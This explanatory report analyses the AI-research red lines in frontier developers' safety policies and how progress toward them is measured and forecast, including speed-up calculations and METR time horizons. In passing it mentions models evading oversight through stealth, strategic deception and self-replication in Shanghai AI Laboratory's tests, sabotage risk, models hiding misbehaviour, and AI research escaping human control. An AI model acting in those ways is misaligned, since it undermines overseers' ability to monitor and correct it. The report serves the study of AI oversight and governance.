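# How Fast Frontier AI Models Approach AI Research Red Lines, and How to Forecast the Crossing

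## What an AI research red line is, and what it means to approach one

An AI research red line is a stated threshold at which AI contributes so much to AI research and development that new safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. AI companies usually call it an "AI R&D threshold". In their interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) defined "red line" more broadly, as any limit whose crossing should bring a big response from AI developers or governments. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its own threshold. The company based that judgement on its rate of progress and the models it expects, rather than on any current model, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

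A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Measurement requires a more precise definition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier for its company if it outscores all the company's earlier models on a chosen benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). By that definition, a company can have a frontier model and still trail the industry.

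AI research and development is the work of making and improving AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four activities: choosing research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and gathering data), running them across many machines, and analysing the results. This includes safety research as well as research that makes models more capable. The paper treats automation as a matter of degree, ranging from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work more coarsely, into engineering and research. It reports that by spring 2026 Claude could match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue.

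Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors and each successor does the same, lies at the far end. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the underlying idea in 1966 as an "intelligence explosion". *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press explainer in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any use of AI to help improve models, and others only to a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the explainer that the weaker kind has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, calls the companies' talk a "hype train".

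### Why the line needs advance warning

Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that it would amplify every other risk, and in 17 that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The interviews are not a representative survey of the field, since the team invited 182 people and recruited some of them because they had already published on self-improvement. Academics in the group were noticeably more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

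The concern about pace is that safeguards may not keep up with models. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and test. At the old pace, models advance by one year's worth of progress in that time. If automated research doubles the pace, they advance by two years' worth, and the safeguard has to hold against a system well beyond the one its designers had in mind. The engineers must then finish in six months or start earlier, which requires warning.

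The key question is whether safety work would in fact lag, and the answer is not obvious. OpenAI points out in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but adds that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace. Chan and colleagues argue that safety may lag because it is harder to measure than capability. Automation works best where success is easy to score, and if a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers cannot easily tell whether a new technique has made it safer. Institutions are slower still, since governments already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and faster AI research does not speed up legislation. However, Chan and colleagues allow that rapid progress might prompt policymakers to act, and that better AI forecasting could help them adapt.

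Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interview-based research estimating that the pace could change by a factor of anywhere from two to 20. The same article lists the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the EU AI Act among the documents that highlight automated AI research as a key concern. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the leading companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. Anterola and colleagues note that the EU act and California's SB 53 increasingly require the safety frameworks that contain these thresholds.

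If a company notices a red line only when a model crosses it, nobody has time to prepare. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore planned "early warning evaluations" in its original framework, which are tests run often enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. The company revised the framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels", meant to help it spot risks sooner.

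The researchers in Field and colleagues' study disagreed about whether red lines are the right instrument, and even supporters thought they were hard to specify. One of them, a forecaster, said that making a line more concrete weakens its connection to the danger that motivated it. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check but may mean little, while "autonomous self-improvement" captures the worry but is very hard to test for. Others feared that a line drawn early would block useful work and one drawn late would be worthless. Several preferred mandatory reporting to any fixed limit.

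### Trajectory, slope, jump and speed-up

This section uses a hypothetical developer to define its terms. The developer releases five models, A to E, six months apart, and scores each on a points scale. The table shows two possible results for model E.

| Model | Month | Score | Slope since the previous model (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | – |
| B | 6 | 105 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 110 | 10 |
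| D | 18 | 120 | 20 |
| E, if D was a jump | 24 | 125 | 10 |
| E, if the trend has steepened | 24 | 130 | 20 |

The trajectory is the path of the scores over time. The slope is the capability gained per unit of time, here 10 points a year from A to C. Model D gains twice as much as its predecessors did. This could be a jump, meaning a one-off gain after which progress returns to its earlier slope, or it could be a change in the slope. Nobody can tell which on the day D is released, but a score of 125 for E would indicate a jump, and a score of 130 would indicate a change in slope.

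The speed-up is the present slope divided by the slope in a baseline period, an earlier period whose rate of progress counts as 1. With A to C as the baseline, the speed-up at D is 20 ÷ 10, or 2. At E it is 1 in the jump case and 2 otherwise. The result also depends on the interval over which we measure the present slope. In the jump case, the slope over the whole year from C to E is 15 points a year, which gives a speed-up of 1.5 even though the developer has already returned to its old pace.

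Anterola and colleagues apply the same calculation to a real model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. They use scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Mythos scored 161, against 145 for a model released 134 days earlier, a gain of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from two Claude models of 2024 and 2025, is about 16.4 points a year, so the speed-up is 2.66. The speed-up rises to 3.29 if Mythos is compared with a more recent predecessor, released 61 days before it. They prefer the longer interval and require at least three months between the models compared.

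They also require a fixed baseline period. If a developer's slope doubles every year, from 10 points to 20 to 40, its speed-up relative to the first year is 1, then 2, then 4. Relative to the previous year, though, its speed-up is always 2, so it would never cross a red line at 3, however steep the slope became.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used a fixed baseline to estimate Anthropic's pace in November 2026. It put the company's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The range is too wide to settle whether the pace has doubled, but the estimate makes the charge of hype harder to sustain because it comes from outside the company and the whole interval is above 1. The puzzle of model D also arises here. In *AI R&D Is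 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased internal models rule out that explanation.

Whether progress looks steady depends on the scale used to measure it. Take the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by more hours with each doubling, but the doubling time stays the same. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is therefore the scale to use for comparing rates. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, which raises the slope from about 1.7 doublings per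 year to 3, a factor of 1.75.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "double the rate of progress" means making two baseline years' worth of progress in one year. If a baseline year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling the productivity of its researchers, which does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

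### Level thresholds and rate thresholds

A model crosses a level threshold when it has a specified capability, such as doing the work of a research team. OpenAI's published milestones have this form, although they are goals, not red lines. The first is a "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days, which the company says it reached by September 2026. The second is an automated researcher by March 2028. A developer crosses a rate threshold when AI progress reaches a specified multiple of its earlier speed. Anthropic's policy includes both kinds of threshold in a single red line.

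The two kinds of threshold respond differently to a trend. If a level threshold is set at 160 points on the invented scale, the time left is the remaining distance divided by the slope. In the jump case, the developer has 35 points to go at 10 a year and arrives in month 66. In the steeper case, it has 30 points to go at 20 a year and arrives in month 42. Any steady upward trend eventually reaches any level, and the slope affects only when.

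If a rate threshold is set at twice the baseline slope, a developer that gains 10 points every year keeps a speed-up of 1. Its score can pass 160 points, and then 500, without bringing it any closer to the threshold. It would get closer only if its yearly gains grew. A weaker developer whose slope has just doubled may cross the threshold while a far stronger developer with steady gains has never approached it.

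Whether gradual or steep progress better predicts a crossing depends on the type of threshold. Gradual progress is enough to predict that a level threshold will be crossed, and the steepness of progress affects when. But gradual progress predicts no crossing of a rate threshold, so that forecast depends entirely on whether the slope is changing.

"Eventually" assumes that the trend holds. Anthropic describes a future, which it thinks unlikely, in which the apparent exponentials turn out to be S-curves and flatten, perhaps because more computing power and data do not produce research judgement. A jump can carry a model over a level threshold early and permanently, but it raises the measured speed-up only temporarily, which is a reason to require that a faster pace last for some months before it counts.

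The two kinds are also related. A model that approaches the level of a research team can do more of the research, which may steepen the slope. Other causes, such as a sudden increase in computing power, can steepen it too. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may deserve extra safety measures whatever its cause, since it also brings other risks sooner. They acknowledge that their rate measure looks backward, because a new model's gain over its predecessor came before the new model could help with research. By the time the scores show faster progress, the developer may already be progressing faster than they indicate.

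### Two rules for forecasting

Forecasters can estimate a date with either of two simple rules. The long-run rule extends the average slope over the whole record, and the recent rule extends the slope of the latest stretch.

On the day of model D's release, with the level threshold at 160, the long-run rule uses the average slope from A to D, about 13 points a year, and predicts a crossing in month 54. The recent rule uses the slope from C to D, 20 points a year, and predicts month 42. If the trend really has steepened, the recent rule is exactly right and the long-run rule is a year late. If D was only a jump, the true date is month 66, so the recent rule has overreacted and is two years too early, while the long-run rule is one year too early.

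Forecasters use both rules, on much the same data. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 extended the seven-month doubling time to forecast tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Anthropic extended the four-month doubling time and expected tasks of days within 2026 and of weeks in 2027. The two forecasts diverge more the further ahead they extend. Anthropic reports 12-hour tasks for early 2026, and a working month of about 160 hours is a little under four doublings beyond that. Reaching it takes until spring 2027 at four months per doubling and until spring 2028 at seven.

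For a rate threshold, neither rule works as it stands, because extending a straight line keeps the speed-up constant. A forecaster who extends the baseline slope will always predict a speed-up of 1, and one who extends the recent slope of the steeper case will always predict 2. By that second forecast, the developer has already reached a red line at 2 and will never reach one at 5. To date a future crossing, the forecaster has to extend the change in the slope, and the date depends heavily on how that change continues. Starting from a slope of 10 points a year, a fivefold speed-up takes 20 years if the slope rises by 2 points a year each year, but a little over two years if the slope doubles each year.

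## Where developers have drawn their lines

AI companies set out their AI research red lines in frontier safety policies, which describe how they intend to keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and lists twelve developers that have published such policies. Companies revise them often, so the wording a reader remembers may no longer apply.

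Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026 it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI in July 2025.

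| Line | Type | Baseline | What counts as crossing | What crossing obliges | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Level | Its own research staff | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Risk reports, with outside review if heavily redacted; delay only in certain competitive situations | Mythos 5.2 not close (November 2026) |
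| Anthropic, acceleration | Rate | Progress without significant AI help | Double the baseline pace, observed or expected, plausibly because of automation | As above | Met on the strength of expected models (10 November 2026) |
| OpenAI, High | Level | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Effect equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security controls | GPT-5 below it (August 2025); later ratings unclear |
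| OpenAI, Critical | Level or rate | Progress in 2024 | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | A halt to further development until Critical-standard safeguards exist | No announced crossing |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate | Historical pace of AI progress | AI use has made progress substantially faster | Safeguards before external or high-risk internal deployment; no halt | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |
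| Google DeepMind, automation | Level | Google's research teams and their cost | A model can do all the work of any team that improves AI | As above | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, yellow | Level | None | Early-warning signs of uncontrolled AI research | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Not crossed by any tested model (July 2025) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, red | Level | None | Intolerable risk from uncontrolled AI research | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Not crossed by any tested model (July 2025) |

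### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic considers its threshold met if either its replacement condition or its acceleration condition holds. In February 2026 it defined acceleration as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It reworded the definition on 2 April, explaining that readers could have mistaken it for a doubling of researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026, policy page update log).

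The current definition, which names no calendar years, requires Anthropic's progress to be twice as fast as each of two baselines that exclude significant AI contributions to research. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without those contributions, and the other is the fastest pace it has sustained without them over at least three model generations.

The requirement to double both matters if research is getting harder. Suppose a developer gained 10 points a year before AI helped with its research, and would now gain only 5 without AI because the easy ideas have run out. If AI brings the gain back to 10, the developer moves twice as fast as it would without AI but no faster than it used to. Anthropic would not count this as a crossing, and it revised the policy in July 2026 partly to settle this case. It reasoned that progress may continue at the same rate if other factors keep offsetting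 the help from AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has been difficult to turn into a workable test. A drawback is that AI could account for half of a developer's progress, as in this example, without the developer crossing the line.

The doubling counts only if Anthropic finds it plausible that automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Plausibility is a low standard of proof for the cause, but it makes sense for a warning because nobody can rerun a year of research without AI to see what would have happened.

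The phrase "observe or expect" makes forecasts count as evidence. Anthropic relied on it for its determination of 10 November. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the determination concerns the direction of the company's research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputes the finding for Mythos, arguing that existing evidence already shows that the model meets the threshold.

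### The policy change of February 2026

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold by fully automating entry-level AI research work. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower line, but said that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the line, Anthropic would have had to show how it had dealt with the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic chose to write a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

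Two weeks later, on 24 February, the company rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research. It has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which covers AI that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

The rewrite also changed what happens at a red line. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it says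 it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

At the AI research threshold, the industry recommendations differ greatly from Anthropic's own plan. The recommendations include a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could steal or misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects the argument about states to require roughly "SL4", a high security standard from the RAND research institute. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development activity, assess its models' alignment systematically, and improve its internal search for ways around its safeguards. The company will publicly grade itself on these goals but says explicitly that they are not hard commitments.

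Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay critical of the change, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated it, goes further and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. The essay lists a promise not to proceed where proceeding would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned, and it asks whether the company benefited from people taking its promises seriously.

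Anthropic may be right that a unilateral pause would achieve little, and outsiders may still be right to discount its present plans, since the company could revise those for the same reason. One argument for milder consequences is that a company that has to stop work when it crosses a line has a strong incentive to find that it has not crossed it, especially when the finding depends on judgement. Anthropic's declaration in November had milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy, which may have made it easier for the company to declare early.

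A pause remains possible. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it is free to pause in any circumstances it considers appropriate, and the policy contains two situations in which it promises to delay development and deployment:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
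- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

"Highly capable" means that a model crosses the AI research threshold. The first promise therefore places the heaviest obligation on the leading developer, but applying it requires evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which rivals have little reason to share. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often be unable to tell whether such a situation applies. Neither promise requires a delay when competitors are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown.

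Anthropic has a firmer duty to seek outside review when it has redacted so much of a risk report on a highly capable model that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. At least one external reviewer must then examine the report and comment publicly. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and the company asks them to publish within 30 days.

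It is unclear how these duties apply to the November determination. A rate threshold applies to a whole company's pace, while the duties apply to particular models, and the stock-market filing does not identify the models that Anthropic expects to meet the threshold. The promise to delay covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast could trigger it. The review requirement, however, applies only once a risk report covers such a model. According to Zinner, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

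### OpenAI's High and Critical lines

OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category in April 2025. Until then, OpenAI had included it in "model autonomy", along with the ability to replicate and to act for long periods without direction. OpenAI separated it because a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration of AI capabilities could have severe consequences that are difficult to predict.

A model crosses the High line if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, relative to how they worked in 2024. The fixed year matters because researchers who use AI every day might notice little improvement from one model to the next, even though they get far more help than they did in 2024.

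Reaching High in self-improvement has modest consequences. OpenAI requires stronger security controls, such as protections against model theft. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment and against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but its table of requirements for self-improvement lists neither. OpenAI treats High in self-improvement mainly as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical.

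The Critical line means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two alternative indicators of it. The leading indicator is a level threshold, a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a rate threshold. It is met when the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks per generation.

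The requirement for several months keeps a single lucky jump from counting, but it also delays the warning. If "several" means three, the developer will have produced about three generations of models before the lagging indicator is met, or more than a year of progress at the 2024 pace. Advance warning therefore depends on the leading indicator, a "superhuman research scientist", which OpenAI does not define further. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that existing models already outperform people at narrow research tasks, so the framework needs a criterion to distinguish these models from a superhuman scientist.

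OpenAI attaches the strictest consequence of the three companies to this line. It will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But the same critique notes that OpenAI has never defined that standard. If OpenAI defines it only once a model crosses the line, it will decide how long the halt lasts when halting would hurt the company most.

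The essay also objects that OpenAI judges itself. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator, while several outside bodies examined biological and cyber risks. Within OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

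A case from cybersecurity suggests what a Critical finding might look like in practice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical line for cyber capabilities. In a separate announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out such capabilities. The company described urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI did not conclude in either statement that a model had crossed the line. A first Critical announcement for self-improvement could well be just as tentative, since ambiguous tests naturally lead developers to conclude that they "cannot rule out" a capability.

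OpenAI rated GPT-5 below the High line for self-improvement in August 2025. It is unclear whether the company has rated any later model High in this category. The "research intern" milestone of September 2026 does not establish that a model has reached the High line. An intern may be less capable than a mid-career engineer, and the milestone is based on what a system can do, while the High line is based on the system's effect on every researcher in the company.

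### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and has two for machine-learning research. In the September 2025 edition of its framework, a model reached the acceleration level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The acceleration level covers only faster progress that AI use has already caused, whereas Anthropic's threshold also covers faster progress that a developer expects.

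Google DeepMind worries that such models could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, because faster AI research can worsen misuse, misalignment and wider disruption at once. The April 2026 edition added a lower "tracked" level for a model's ability to evade oversight (stealth) and understand its own circumstances (situational awareness). That level belongs to the same risk group but does not measure research ability.

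Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations with an alert threshold for each critical level. A model should trigger the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so setting the threshold requires a forecast. The company says it may test more often or move the thresholds if models advance too fast for the existing safety buffer. It may also move a threshold that a model has already reached, provided the model remains far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but outsiders then have little to hold the company to.

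For most dangers, a developer has to assume that someone else will try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. It therefore also accepts evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own work. This evidence avoids some of the weakness of benchmarks, but only the company can see it.

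After a model crosses a line, Google DeepMind can keep developing it without the safeguards required for deployment. Before releasing the model outside the company or putting it to high-risk internal use, the company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and support its assessment with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. It must also protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) to a recommended standard, or find the existing protection adequate on other grounds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the framework's new edition an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

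According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both the acceleration and automation levels as not reached. FutureSearch also places Google DeepMind well short of the alert thresholds as of October 2026. If so, Google DeepMind is still outside its own warning zone, which is a stronger statement than "not reached".

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

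Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework places a model in a green, yellow or red zone for each type of risk. Developers can deploy a green-zone model routinely but must keep monitoring it. A model that crosses the yellow line, which marks early-warning signs, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The red line marks intolerable risk, and the framework prescribes suspending development, deployment or both for a model that crosses it. Evaluators choose the zone by considering the model's operating environment, the source of the threat and the capabilities that would enable harm.

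The Shanghai framework's AI research category concerns "uncontrolled" AI research, meaning research that escapes human control. Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by how much research AI does or how fast progress becomes, whether or not people remain in charge. A laboratory whose models did most of its research under effective supervision could therefore be close to the American thresholds and still have a case for staying in the Shanghai framework's green zone. The framework's lines are all level thresholds, because they apply to individual models and not to the speed of a company.

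In July 2025 the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report in which it tested recent models from several developers against these lines. None crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, and none crossed a red line in any category. Some reasoning models entered the yellow zone for self-replication and for strategic deception, both of which would matter if an AI doing research escaped control. Because the laboratory tests other developers' models, its results can be compared across companies, unlike self-assessments. But it lacks the internal evidence about research productivity that Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on.

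For uncontrolled AI research, a later edition (version 1.5, February 2026) instead tested for "mis-evolution", in which an AI agent's behaviour deteriorates as the agent expands its own memory and tools. This test is more relevant to control, but it doesn't measure research ability. The two editions' results therefore can't show a trend, and the July 2025 result is too old to describe the models of late 2026.

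### One pace, different lines

Suppose a developer gained 10 points a year in 2024 and 20 points a year in 2025, over three model generations, and now gains 45. Assume that the 2025 speedup came from more computing power and staff, that the developer would still gain 20 points a year without AI, and that automation accounts for the other 25 points and seems likely to speed up progress further.

The developer has crossed Anthropic's line, which is 40 points against a baseline of 20. It has not crossed the line in OpenAI's rate indicator for Critical, which is 50 points against the 2024 baseline of 10. A model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes about four and a half, slightly too long to meet that indicator. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the increase is substantial, which seems hard to deny at more than four times the 2024 pace.

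The example also shows why the headline multiples are misleading. The lines at two times and five times are only 10 points apart, at 40 and 50 points a year, because the developer's pace doubled between the two baselines. If AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, Anthropic could not use that year as its baseline. If the developer would have gained only 10 points that year without AI, Anthropic's line would drop to 20 points a year, which the developer had already reached in 2025. A disagreement over the cause of past progress can therefore move the line by a factor of two. Zinner reports that in August 2026 Anthropic attributed the 2025 speed-up to factors other than AI, which gives the higher line.

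METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a speed-up of about 1.9, just below two and far below five. METR did not measure it from OpenAI's 2024 baseline, so it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's line.

A speedup must also last long enough to cross these thresholds. A developer that progresses at five times its baseline pace for six weeks and then returns to normal makes about 1.5 years' worth of progress in that year. That is less than the doubling Anthropic's threshold requires, and six weeks is shorter than the several months OpenAI's requires.

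A developer can also cross a level threshold while progress continues at an ordinary pace. For example, its models might be able to replace every researcher at four times the cost of the staff, yet barely speed up progress because experiments have to wait for scarce computing power. Anthropic's replacement condition would hold, since the cost is within a factor of five, but its acceleration condition would not. At ten times the cost of the staff, the replacement condition would fail too. OpenAI's leading indicator has no cost limit, so even these more expensive models might count as superhuman research scientists and require a halt.

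## How progress toward a line is measured

Most of the public evidence on how close a developer has come to its red line is in hours or index points, though no company has defined its red line in either unit. METR publishes time horizons in hours, and Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in points. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, and METR's estimate that the company has nearly doubled its pace is based on it.

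### From test results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because models quickly reach the top of most benchmarks and scores on different benchmarks are not directly comparable. The paper puts all tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled human needs to complete them.

The 170 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking which of four file names is a shell script. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A program scores every attempt, and partial progress on a hard task usually counts as failure.

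To time the longer tasks, the team used attempts by professionals with about five years' experience on average, who worked in the same computing environment as the models and earned bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. Only about half of the 558 attempts succeeded, and the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Six machine-learning research tasks instead all count as eight hours long, and a model succeeds at one if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

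Each model then attempts each task several times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve describes the decline:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half, whatever the value of β. The curve is fitted to the logarithm of task length, so only the ratio of t to h matters, and going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty.

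Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of five lengths, and an invented model attempts each task six times.

| Human time | Successes in 60 attempts | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50 | 83% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 36 | 60% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24 | 40% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 17% | 20% |

The best fit has h = 60 minutes and β = 1. When β is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t, so they are even on a one-hour task, two to one on a half-hour task and four to one on a 15-minute task. Odds of four to one mean an 80% chance of success, so this model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

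Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Between these two models, the 50% horizon doubled about every four months and the 80% horizon about every ten and a half. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times at the two levels over 2019–2025, 212 and 213 days. Still, the 80% horizon is more relevant to concerns about AI doing research without supervision, since a researcher who fails half the time needs someone to catch the failures.

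METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on each one can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

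The doubling time comes from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the models' horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so a test that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models makes every model's horizon too long. If all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, the slope and the doubling time stay the same.

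*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the time humans take to complete each task, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by nearly five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

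The slope may also be biased. If the strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks look shorter than they should, so METR has understated the horizons of recent models and the true trend is steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Why readings blur near the top of a test

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of about 15 months of progress if the estimate doubles every four months.

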